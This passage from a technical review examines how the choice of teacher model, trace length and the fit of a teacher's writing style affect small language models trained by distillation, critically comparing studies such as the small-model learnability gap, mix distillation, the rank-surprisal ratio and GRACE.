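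The winning teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, had an unusual advantage, however. The same team had built it from Qwen2.5-32B, the model that served as the student, so teacher and student began with identical parameters. The student also followed much the same fine-tuning recipe as its teacher had, and it came within about two points of the teacher on both AIME tests. Tian and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the traces, citing their lower perplexity and wider range of lengths. But they measured perplexity with their own 32-billion-parameter model, which may have given the traces lower perplexity because it was related to the model that wrote them. The experiment can't show whether the student did well because of the traces' quality or because of its similarity to the teacher.

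The other two teachers, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1, have no such tie to the team, and the stronger one generally produced the better student. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 11.5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, and its student scored 9.4 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's student. DeepSeek-R1's student did better only on the 500-problem MATH sample, scoring 95.8 against 93.9.

### Teachers without training in the task

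Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied weaker models and shorter answers. They used three methods to distill Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 models into smaller models from the same families, then tested the students on six sets of math problems and eight of commonsense questions. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The maximum length in training was 256 tokens, far too short for the reasoning traces in the other studies.

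The researchers correlated each student's improvement with its teacher's performance. The correlation was −0.01 for the math average and −0.30 for the commonsense average, neither distinguishable from zero. It varied across individual tests. Students of better teachers tended to improve more on SingleEq, a set of simple word problems (0.35), but less on the harder half of the science test ARC (−0.41). The researchers conclude that a teacher's performance has a minimal effect.

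Pooling students of different sizes may hide some of the benefit of a stronger teacher. The correlation between a student's size and its improvement in math was −0.66, so larger students tended to gain less. Larger students also need still larger teachers, so the strongest teachers were disproportionately paired with the students that had the least to gain. A fairer test would compare different teachers for the same student.

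In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues used teachers that they had not fine-tuned on the kind of task being taught, and the students' performance fell by as much as 40%. They treat this "task expertise" as separate from the teacher's performance. The two findings fit together more simply if fine-tuning raises the teacher's score on the task. The gap between teachers with and without fine-tuning would then matter a great deal, while the remaining differences among fine-tuned teachers would matter little. But fine-tuning also teaches a model the expected answer format, and Phi-4's missing code markers show how much damage the wrong format can do.

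### Where the stronger teacher wins

The clearest case of a stronger teacher producing better students comes from *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which trained students with fewer than a billion parameters to summarize and classify text. Both teachers had 8 billion parameters, but only one reasoned before answering. On a checklist for summaries, the reasoning teacher scored 88.6 and the other 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9 respectively, a gap nearly as large as the 20-point gap between the teachers.

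This result is unusually solid because it held across three random seeds, with leads of 19.1, 17.5 and 17.9 points. The weaker teacher's student did no better than the same model without fine-tuning, while the other student gained 18.7 points. The advantage did not extend to classification. The best student there scored 66.3 and came from a third teacher, a larger model whose dataset also included synthetic examples. The students of the two smaller teachers scored 55.3 and 57.8.

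In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the student helps select parts of a long reasoning trace while the teacher is still writing it. Among the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the one with 32 billion parameters was consistently a better teacher than those with 14 and 7 billion. But a larger teacher was not always better, because the 32-billion-parameter version also beat the full DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times larger. It beat QwQ-32B, which is the same size, as well. QwQ-32B did well in the other studies, so its strength as a teacher may depend on the student or the selection method.

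Whether a stronger teacher helps can also depend on the student's design. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) compared 0.4-billion-parameter students that learned math from teachers with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. The researchers had pretrained all the models themselves, which avoids style differences between model families, and kept the data, its order and the number of training steps the same. An ordinary student stopped improving as the teachers grew, but a recurrent student, which carries results of its computation from one token to the next, kept improving. The evidence is clearest on the 500-problem MATH sample. On GSM8K, moving from a 2.0- to a 3.9-billion-parameter teacher added only about one point.

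In Kim and colleagues' test with fixed questions, stronger teachers also produced higher-scoring students every time, perhaps because the teachers' own scores covered a wider range.

Other experiments have mixed results even with a single pair of models:

- *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) used Qwen3-14B to teach chemistry to Qwen3-8B. The student improved by 6.5 points on one category of test but lost 3.9 and 5.0 points on two others. Data from a specialist version of the 8-billion-parameter model itself gave a better balance, with the same filter and the same number of examples.
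- *FutureMind* (2026) passes a teacher's way of planning to a small model that answers questions requiring several facts. Small teachers made the student worse. A 72-billion-parameter teacher did well on some tests, but with a 7-billion-parameter student its averages on two measures of accuracy were 40.5 and 44.4, compared with 41.4 and 46.8 for a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

The *FutureMind* results suggest that benchmark scores are useful for excluding teachers that are poor at the task, but not for reliably ranking the rest. Someone choosing among several good teachers would learn more by training the intended student on a few thousand examples from each, as in the 55-pair grid, than by comparing the teachers' benchmark scores.

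## Whether small students fail to learn from strong reasoners

The best teacher may depend on the size of the student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) claimed that students with up to about 3 billion parameters learn better from short reasoning traces or small teachers, while larger students learn better from long traces or large teachers. The paper called this the small model learnability gap. It resembles the capacity gap in pretraining, except that these students imitate the teacher's written solutions instead of its probabilities.

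### Ten students and two pairs of teachers

Li and colleagues trained ten students, six from the Qwen2.5 family and four from the Llama family, on teacher solutions to the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. To compare trace lengths, they used two teachers with 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B-Preview writes long traces that reconsider earlier steps and backtrack, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes short solutions. To compare teacher sizes, they used Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. A student's score is its average accuracy on MATH, GSM8K, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. The table shows differences between these averages, in points.

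| Student | Long traces minus short traces | Large teacher minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

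The results for trace length are fairly strong. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 10.7 points lower with long traces than with short ones on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K, which has 1,319. Those differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test problems. The 32-billion-parameter student gained most from long traces on the hardest tests, improving by 30 points on AIME and 13 on OlympiadBench. The researchers trained their largest students with a different method, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. This doesn't explain why long traces hurt small students and helped large ones, because they also helped the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, which were trained in the same way as the smaller ones.

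The results for teacher size are much weaker. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC 40, yet each counts for a fifth of the average, so one AMC problem moves the average by half a point. The smallest student averaged 3.5 points lower with the large teacher than with the small one, and five AMC problems account for 2.5 of those points. On MATH, it scored 0.9 points lower. Li and colleagues also tried two other pairs of teachers, from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and the same student's average was only 0.6 and 0.7 points lower with the larger teacher.

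Across all three pairs, students of up to 3 billion parameters scored lower on MATH with the larger teacher in 12 of 15 comparisons, by about one point on average. A larger teacher may therefore be slightly worse for a small student, but this effect is far smaller than that of long traces.

### One long trace to four short ones

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy, mix distillation, which combines long and short traces in a ratio of one to four. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 with the mixture, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long ones. The researchers suggest that the student picks up useful habits from the long traces, such as trying an alternative approach, without their excessive length. Responses averaged 1,249 tokens after training on the mixture, 576 after short traces and 3,385 after long ones.

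They also mixed solutions from the large and small teachers, again in a ratio of one to four. The same student scored 39.7 with the large teacher alone, 39.4 with the small one alone, and 45.8 with the mixture. This gain of about six points is harder to explain, because the solutions in both datasets are short and correct.

### What the comparison left out

Kajitsuka and colleagues offered an explanation in April 2026. In the published code, mix distillation made one-tenth as many updates to the student's parameters as ordinary distillation, over the same number of passes through the data. Fewer updates meant less damage to what the student could already do. When they gave both methods the same number of examples per update, ordinary distillation from the large teacher did as well as mix distillation or better. They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter student on 500 MATH problems, so the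 result doesn't show how much of the gain for Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter students would remain after the same change.

Kajitsuka and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' experiment with the same data and training settings, and found that most students had got worse. In the first table, an advantage for short traces therefore often means only a smaller decline. The cause of the decline is uncertain. The students had already had extensive training in mathematics, and the new solutions may have been worse than the ones they had learned from before, or just different in style.

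The original comparison also removed one of the main advantages of a strong teacher, its ability to solve more problems. Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved. This helps isolate the effect of the writing, but it left only 4,539 of the 7,500 problems in the comparison of teacher sizes. In practice, anyone using the large teacher would also keep the problems that only it could solve.

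In the comparison of teacher sizes, the small teacher had 3 billion parameters, so every student with 7 billion or more was larger than its small teacher, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student was the same model as its small teacher. The apparent benefit of large teachers for large students therefore comes partly from comparing large teachers with one that nobody would choose for those students.

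### Fifteen tasks where students had more to learn

Kajitsuka and colleagues then designed an experiment closer to the choice a developer would face. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks such as sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, and closing a sequence of brackets. They kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average score was at least 30 points above the students'. Most tasks had 150 training problems and 100 test problems. Each teacher supplied all its correct solutions, and every student was smaller than its teachers.

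Training helped consistently on 11 tasks in the comparison of teacher sizes and on 10 in the comparison of trace lengths. The researchers counted a task as showing a gap effect if the less capable teacher produced better students at the smallest student sizes and this lead shrank or reversed for larger students. This pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks for teacher size and 2 of the 10 for trace length.

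Averaging the paper's individual scores over all 15 tasks shows which students the effect applies to. The scores before training cover all of each task's problems, while the scores after training cover only the test problems.

| Qwen2.5 student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
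| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Three of the four students each did about two points better with the 72-billion-parameter teacher than with the smaller one, but the smallest student did 4.4 points better with the smaller teacher. All four did slightly better with long traces, and the smallest gained the most from them, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found in mathematics. The choice of teacher mattered much less than whether the student trained at all.

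The counts of 8 and 2 are weaker evidence than these averages. If two models were equally good teachers, the less capable one would still lead by chance at the smallest size in about half of the tasks, and its lead would then tend to shrink at other sizes. Neither count clearly differs from what chance could produce. Most results come from single runs, and a score on 100 test problems has a standard error of up to 5 points.

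The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds each and found no consistent gap. However, they chose tasks on which they had seen no gap effect or little benefit from training, so the repeats don't show whether the eight gaps were real. In another test, with Gemma 2 teachers, a gap appeared in one of five tasks.

### More solutions or better ones

Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend the stronger teacher when two candidates differ widely in performance and training helps the student. Their clearest example is the bracket task, Dyck Languages. The 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 31.6% and supplied 49 correct solutions, while the 72-billion-parameter teacher scored 61.2% and supplied 90. Students of every size did better with the larger teacher, by 18.5 points on average.

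Most of that lead came from the number of solutions. When the researchers kept only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the average difference between their students fell to 3.25 points. In word sorting, the other task with a wide difference between teachers, the difference fell from 5 points to 1.75. Over all 15 tasks, the same filter turned the larger teacher's average lead of 0.5 points into a deficit of 1.4.

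The advice therefore rests mainly on two tasks with very little training data, where 40 extra solutions nearly doubled the dataset. The advice may matter less when a developer has hundreds of thousands of problems or can sample the weaker teacher again. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not resample either teacher.

Broader evidence supports the advice to check first whether training helps. On three tasks just below the 30-point threshold, training was unreliable with every pair of teachers. After training, a 7-billion-parameter student's score at counting objects fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

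### Long traces and the smallest students

The BIG-Bench Hard results provide little evidence about very long traces. In a test with responses capped at 4,000 tokens, students of the long-trace teacher averaged only 339 to 449 tokens, compared with 235 to 299 for students of the short-trace teacher. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the student trained on long traces averaged 3,385 tokens. The favorable result on puzzles therefore does not rule out a penalty on long mathematical reasoning.

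In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) measured that penalty by comparing students' scores before and after training. They fine-tuned nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. With 8,000 traces, even a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 50% to 45%, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy.

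Training on more data reversed much of the loss. The 14-billion-parameter student scored well above its original level with 16,000 traces, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored slightly above its own with 32,000. Two of the smallest students did not regain their original scores even with 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 14% to 11%, and Gemma 3 fell from 24% to 15%. Li and colleagues had trained on about 5,400 long traces, fewer than the smallest dataset here, so their result for the 1.5-billion-parameter student may partly reflect too little data. However, these comparisons are with the untrained student, so they don't show whether short traces would still be better than long ones with larger datasets.

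Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate over longer responses. If each step is correct with probability $q$ and the student never repairs a mistake, the chance that all $n$ steps are correct is $q^n$. At $q = 0.99$, this is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Small students seem to learn to imitate checking before they learn to repair their mistakes, which long traces are supposed to teach. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen responses with signs of reflection rose from below 5% to about 75%. On simple arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter student's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy fell sharply.

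Many failures happen because the student never finishes its answer, rather than because of a chain of small errors. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that repetition caused more than 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on long DeepSeek-R1 traces.

In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They made a series of teachers by blending the parameters of a reasoning model and a short-answer model. The students' accuracy rose as the teachers' solutions became shorter, mostly because the students completed more of their answers before reaching the length limit. But short solutions were not a sufficient remedy, since students scored lower after training than before in 41 of the 54 student-teacher combinations, including some where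 the teacher was the unblended short-answer model.

Experiments with blended teachers also give some support to the idea behind mix distillation. In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) again found that short traces were better for students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while long traces were marginally better at 7 billion. When they blended the short-trace and long-trace teachers, an intermediate blend usually produced the best 3-billion-parameter student. A moderate amount of reasoning may suit such students even if the original gains from mixing came largely from the number of updates.

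Length can't be the whole explanation, since the 3-billion-parameter student in the 55-pair comparison did worst with the shortest traces, though even those ran to thousands of tokens. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) still treats the gap as an established fact, citing it as a reason why even a correct trace may be hard for a small model to learn from.

### Weak teachers for easy problems, strong ones for hard

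If a strong teacher is too difficult for a beginner to learn from, the student could start with a weaker one. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, combined this idea, called progressive distillation, with a curriculum, which orders problems from easy to hard. They ranked problems by the number of steps in a written solution or by the student's loss. The weaker teacher supplied solutions for the easier half, and the stronger teacher for the harder half.

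The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 students, averaged over three runs, with problems ranked by the student's loss. The student had 3 billion parameters for MATH and 0.5 billion for the rest. StrategyQA tests commonsense reasoning, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 47.5 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Weaker teacher only | 44.9 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 45.4 |
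| Stronger teacher only | 44.6 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 45.5 |
| Easy to hard, one teacher (better of the two) | 45.2 | 55.3 | 52.4 | 46.9 |
| Weaker then stronger teacher, unsorted problems | 46.0 | 55.0 | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| Easy to hard, weaker then stronger teacher | 48.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 48.8 |
| Easy to hard, stronger then weaker teacher | 45.1 | 55.2 | 52.5 | 46.3 |

The full method beat the better single teacher by 1.6 to 3.7 points, and reversing the teachers removed nearly all the gain. Standard deviations between runs were mostly around one point, so the improvement is probably real. On the last two benchmarks, much of the improvement over the untrained students reflects formatting, since those students often failed to end with an answer in the required form.

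The reason for the improvement is less clear. Students trained by either single teacher scored almost the same on every benchmark, so these experiments show no capacity gap for the method to close. Cao and colleagues argue that the best teacher depends on the difficulty of the problem. To support this, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on only the easiest or the hardest fifth of GSM8K. With the easy problems, the student scored 44.0% using a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 43.2% using a 7-billion-parameter one. With the hard problems, it scored 42.0% using the smaller teacher and 42.4% using the larger. Differences this small could be noise, and they can't easily account for a gain of more than three points on the same benchmark.

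The solutions were also short, with limits of 256 to 1,024 tokens, so the experiments don't test whether a gradual introduction would help a small student with long reasoning traces. Adding the schedule to on-policy distillation, where the student already trains on its own responses, brought no benefit.

### Size or prior knowledge

Li and colleagues define the gap by the number of parameters, but some of their results suggest that knowledge matters too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, showed a much smaller penalty from long traces than the general model of the same size. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, showed a larger penalty than instruction-tuned models of the same size.

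A later experiment leaves the same ambiguity. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, took solutions to each problem from two large teachers and trained students on either the most or the least probable one, using the probabilities each student assigned before training. After five passes through the data, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 57.6% on MATH with the probable solutions and 44.4% with the improbable ones. The 8-billion-parameter student did better with the improbable solutions on nine of ten benchmarks, though often by only a point or two.

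The two students differed in more than size. The larger one belonged to the newer Qwen3 family and was much better at mathematics before training on the difficult solutions, while the 7-billion-parameter student, which also tended to favor improbable solutions, was a mathematics specialist. A small student with strong prior training might learn from traces that a general model of the same size cannot. Li and colleagues' study offers some evidence for this, but from only one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models.

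## How well the teacher's text fits the student

Two correct solutions to the same problem can have very different effects on a student. For the pencil problem, one solution might read "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 15 = 33", much as the student would write it. Another might write the same arithmetic in notation the student rarely uses, such as "n := 4·12 − 15, ∴ n = 33". Every unexpected token adds to the SFT loss, which means much of the training on the second solution goes toward learning the notation.

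A solution can also be so familiar that training on it barely changes the student, as happens with very easy problems. Useful text lies between these extremes, and researchers have proposed several ways to find it before training.

### The rank-surprisal ratio

Average surprisal is the obvious measure of familiarity, but it doesn't separate an unusual, sensible token from one that is out of place. Yang, Lai and colleagues, who ran the comparison of 55 teacher-student pairs, also use the token's rank. The token to which the student gives the highest probability has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a trace is

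$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the rank of token $k$ and $s_k$ its surprisal. A lower ratio is better. High surprisal lowers it, because the text holds something new, and high rank numbers raise it, because the text is unlike anything the student would write.

Here are three invented ways to get to 48 pencils, each four tokens long:

| Text | Student's probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
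|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 12 =" | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.49 | 8.2 |
| "Four dozen makes 48" | 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 7 | 4.71 | 1.5 |
| "Put n := 48" | 0.01, 0.05, 0.002, 0.3 | 20, 5, 90, 2 | 117 | 15.02 | 7.8 |

Plain surprisal would favor the first text, which the student could have written itself, but the ratio favors the second text, where most tokens are the student's second choice. In the third text, the token ":=" accounts for 90 of the 117 rank points. The cap of 100 limits this effect, since a token at rank 20,000 would otherwise push the ratio into the hundreds.

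The formula is an average of each token's own ratio $r_k/s_k$, weighted by surprisal:

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k\,(r_k/s_k)}{\sum_k s_k} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

An unweighted average fails because many tokens in real text are almost certain, so their surprisal is nearly zero and their ratios are enormous. The average for some datasets came to tens of millions.

The researchers derived the ratio from a simulation of a student with two writing patterns, one dominant and one rarer. Tokens from the rarer pattern had an average probability of 0.10 and an average rank of 4.3. Tokens from a pattern the student lacked had a similar average probability, 0.08, but an average rank of 11.6. The simulation shows how rank can separate a rare pattern from an unfamiliar one. It doesn't show that the rarer pattern makes better training data, which the researchers assumed.

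### What the ratio predicts

The evidence for that assumption comes from the 55 teacher-student pairs. For each student, the researchers compared the eleven teachers' ratios with the student's scores after training on each teacher's traces.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with student scores |
|---|---|
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |
| Average rank | 0.59 |
| Average length of a trace | 0.53 |
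| Quality, as rated by a language model | 0.52 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.33 |

Results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 student show why surprisal does worse than the ratio. Among six teachers, Magistral-Small wrote the most predictable traces, with an average surprisal of 0.55, but the student scored 47.6 after training on them and 52.0 after training on Qwen-3-8B's, which had a surprisal of 0.65. GPT-OSS-20B's traces had a surprisal of 1.36, and the student scored only 42.7. The ratio ranked these three teachers in the same order as the student's scores, with Qwen-3-8B first at 2.89, Magistral-Small behind it at 3.09 and GPT-OSS-20B last at 3.83.

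Surprisal was a much better guide for the smallest student (correlation 0.70) than for the largest (0.24). This agrees with Dang and colleagues, whose small student learned more from probable solutions, while a larger one usually learned more from improbable ones.

Average surprisal is also affected by step length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that choosing traces by the student's average log-probability consistently favors those with longer steps, likely in part because the opening of a step is hard to predict and counts for less of the average when the step is long. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) argues that averaging over the whole trace obscures the useful signal, and proposes scoring each step with only a short stretch of preceding text as context. In the 55 pairs, this local version reached a correlation of 0.51, hardly better than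 ordinary surprisal.

The correlation of 0.86 is probably somewhat inflated, because it depends on where the ranks are capped. With a cap of 50, or with none, it falls to 0.70, close to the 0.65 from measuring length and counting certain words. A cap of 500 gives 0.82. The chosen cap of 100 gives the highest value of the four, on the same eleven teachers as the headline result. The ratio needs little data, though, since the correlation was the same with 200 traces per teacher as with 5,000.

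### Choosing traces and choosing teachers

A measure that only correlated with good data might be useless for selecting it, so Yang, Lai and colleagues tried that too. From the 33 traces for each problem, the researchers kept one by various rules and trained all five students on the results. These are averages over the students:

| Rule for choosing a trace | Average student score |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.0 |
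| Lowest surprisal | 45.1 |
| Highest rated quality | 48.5 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 51.3 |
| All traces from the student's best single teacher | 50.7 |

Selecting by the ratio beat random selection by more than seven points. It also slightly beat using the best single teacher, which a developer could identify only by first training the student on every teacher's data.

The test of choosing whole teachers is less convincing. The researchers took 200 traces from each of six teachers and ranked the teachers by ratio for every student. The top two choices gave an average score of 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the two teachers that were actually best and 45.6 for a choice by surprisal. But the first choice was Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for all five students, and that model also had the highest benchmark score of the six. Choosing by benchmark score would have given the same first choice each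 time. In this test, the ratio improved on benchmark scores only in the second choice. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking had the second-highest benchmark score but was a poor teacher, and the ratio usually ranked DeepSeek-R1 above it.

### Better-looking solutions, worse students

Switching from one of the 33 traces to another changes the author, length, wording and method all at once. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the problems fixed and changed how the solutions were written.

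Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted 100,000 mathematics problems eight times each, and one correct solution was kept for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. These solutions formed the first dataset. GPT-5.2 produced the second by repairing them, with instructions to change as little as possible, and the third by solving the same problems from scratch. The fourth used the reference solutions that came with the problems. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, rated all four datasets.

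The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct to each make a set of repairs that kept the student's own style. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Dynamic fine-tuning, the researchers' preferred method, is a variant of SFT.

| Solutions | Reward score | Perplexity for the student | Dynamic fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT |
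|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.1 | 22.7 |
| Own, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Reference solutions | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2 from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| Own, repaired by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.2 | – |
| Own, repaired by Qwen 72B in the student's style | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.1 | – |

In the first four rows, accuracy under dynamic fine-tuning falls as the reward score rises. The student lost three points with the ordinary repairs but more than regained them with the repairs in its own style. Qian and colleagues conclude that a strong model's corrections help, but that its writing style can cancel the benefit.

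"Style" in these experiments includes the method of solution as well as spacing and phrasing. In one example, the student solves an age puzzle by trying 13, 14, 15 and 16 in turn until the equation gives a whole number. GPT-5.2's repair replaces the trials with a line of modular arithmetic. Qian and colleagues treat this as a more compact presentation, but it is also a different method, and perhaps one that a small model can't carry out reliably.

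The training method may be responsible for part of the result. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The "sg" means that the training program treats the factor as a fixed number, so a token with probability 0.05 has a twentieth of its usual influence. This method favors familiar text, since the student learns little from the parts it didn't expect. With ordinary SFT, the solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch gave the best result of the four, despite having by far the highest perplexity. Also under ordinary SFT, GPT-5.2's solutions beat the student's own for two of the four students in the study and did worse for the other two.

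The size of the effect is also uncertain. About two-thirds of the three-point loss from ordinary repairs comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. At a lower learning rate, the loss shrank to 0.2 or 1.4 points, depending on the batch size. All the datasets contain only problems that the student could already solve, so the comparison leaves out a strong teacher's solutions to harder problems.

The two sets of repairs by GPT-5.2 are the cleanest comparison, because the same model corrected the same solutions under different instructions. The students trained on them ended four points apart. Perplexity explains little of that difference, since it was 1.85 for one set and 1.78 for the other. The set that produced the better student also had the higher reward score, so a high reward score is not harmful in itself.

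Qian and colleagues discuss an earlier result that seems to conflict with theirs. OpenMathInstruct-2, which introduced a mathematics dataset of the same name, found that a strong teacher's solutions were better training data than an equal number from a weaker model. Qian and colleagues point out that all those solutions followed one concise format. When the format is the same, the remaining difference may be the stronger model's better reasoning.

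### Letting the student choose during generation

Another method uses the student to choose among the teacher's partial solutions during generation, rather than rewriting finished ones. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, QwQ-32B starts each trace with 16 alternative openings of up to 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter student calculates its perplexity on each, and the teacher continues from the openings most predictable to the student. There are eight alternatives in the next round and four in each later round. The final dataset contains 8,500 traces with correct answers.

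Students trained this way averaged 34.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.0 for standard distillation. Choosing continuations at random gave 31.3, so only about 3.6 points of the gain come from the student choosing familiar ones. Choosing the least predictable continuations gave 27.9. The student also needed 3,000 ordinary traces from the teacher first, to learn the format. Without them the method gave only 29.1.

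The least surprising text came from the student itself, and training on its own correct solutions gave only 24.3. That fits the idea that familiar text holds little new information. Training only on problems it solved may also leave a student with fewer and easier problems. Qian and colleagues, whose finding looks like the opposite, used the same problems in every dataset.

Shorter traces may also explain the gain, since very small students often do better with them. The selected traces averaged 5,050 tokens, about 1,100 fewer than those from a competing selection method whose students scored 33.1. With a choice every 4,000 tokens, the student influences a typical trace of that length only once or twice.

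### Predicting a good teacher from gradients

Surprisal and rank measure how well a response matches the student's predictions. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, a score based on the gradient, which describes how training on each response would change the student's parameters. The score is low when a teacher's responses would produce small changes in similar directions.

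To calculate it, they collect four responses from the teacher to each of 512 questions. They compute the student's gradient for every response, compress it to 512 numbers and adjust it for length. They then split the questions into $C=10$ groups and compare each group with the other nine:

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\text{Tr}\!\left(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ measures how large the gradients in group $i$ are in each direction. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ measures how common each direction is in the other groups, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero.

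Suppose there are only two directions, and the other groups' gradients lie 80% along the first and 20% along the second. A gradient of length 1 along the first direction adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the score. The same gradient along the second adds 1/0.2 = 5. A response therefore raises the score more when it pushes the student in a direction that the other responses mostly don't. The researchers prove that, for a single training update of a particular kind, the score limits how much the student can depend on any one question. A student that depends heavily on single questions is likely to have memorized them.

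The GRACE experiments covered 15 teachers at eight sampling temperatures, which control how random the responses are. On GSM8K, the correlation between GRACE and student accuracy was 0.86 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student and 0.74 for an OLMo student of the same size. The teacher's own accuracy had a correlation of only 0.11 with the Llama student's. The student trained by the strongest teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student. The student of the teacher with the lowest GRACE score came within 0.3 points of the best. On MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter student, selecting the teacher by GRACE gave a result 3.9 points below the best, while using the strongest teacher gave one at least 5.9 points below.

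These teachers wrote short solutions. GRACE did much worse on long reasoning traces, where its correlation averaged 0.59 across the 55 pairs and was only 0.25 for the 14-billion-parameter student. Panigrahi and colleagues also explain that if a teacher repeats itself, the repetitions become easy to predict, the gradients shrink and GRACE gives an excellent score, no matter how little the student learns. In a first test on science questions, GRACE made the opposite error and gave very poor scores to some teachers that produced strong students.

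### A hundred tokens of paraphrase

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a test that takes much less compute because it doesn't require full traces. They ask each candidate teacher to restate a problem in its own words, measure the student's average loss on the first 100 tokens of the restatement, and choose the teacher with the lowest loss. The restatement contains almost none of the solution, so the test should reflect the teacher's language rather than the difficulty of its reasoning.

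They checked it with six teachers and one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training the student on each teacher's solutions to the same 1,000 problems. Teachers with a higher loss on their paraphrases produced worse students. The signal disappeared when the researchers skipped the request for a paraphrase and measured the loss on the first tokens of the teachers' ordinary reasoning:

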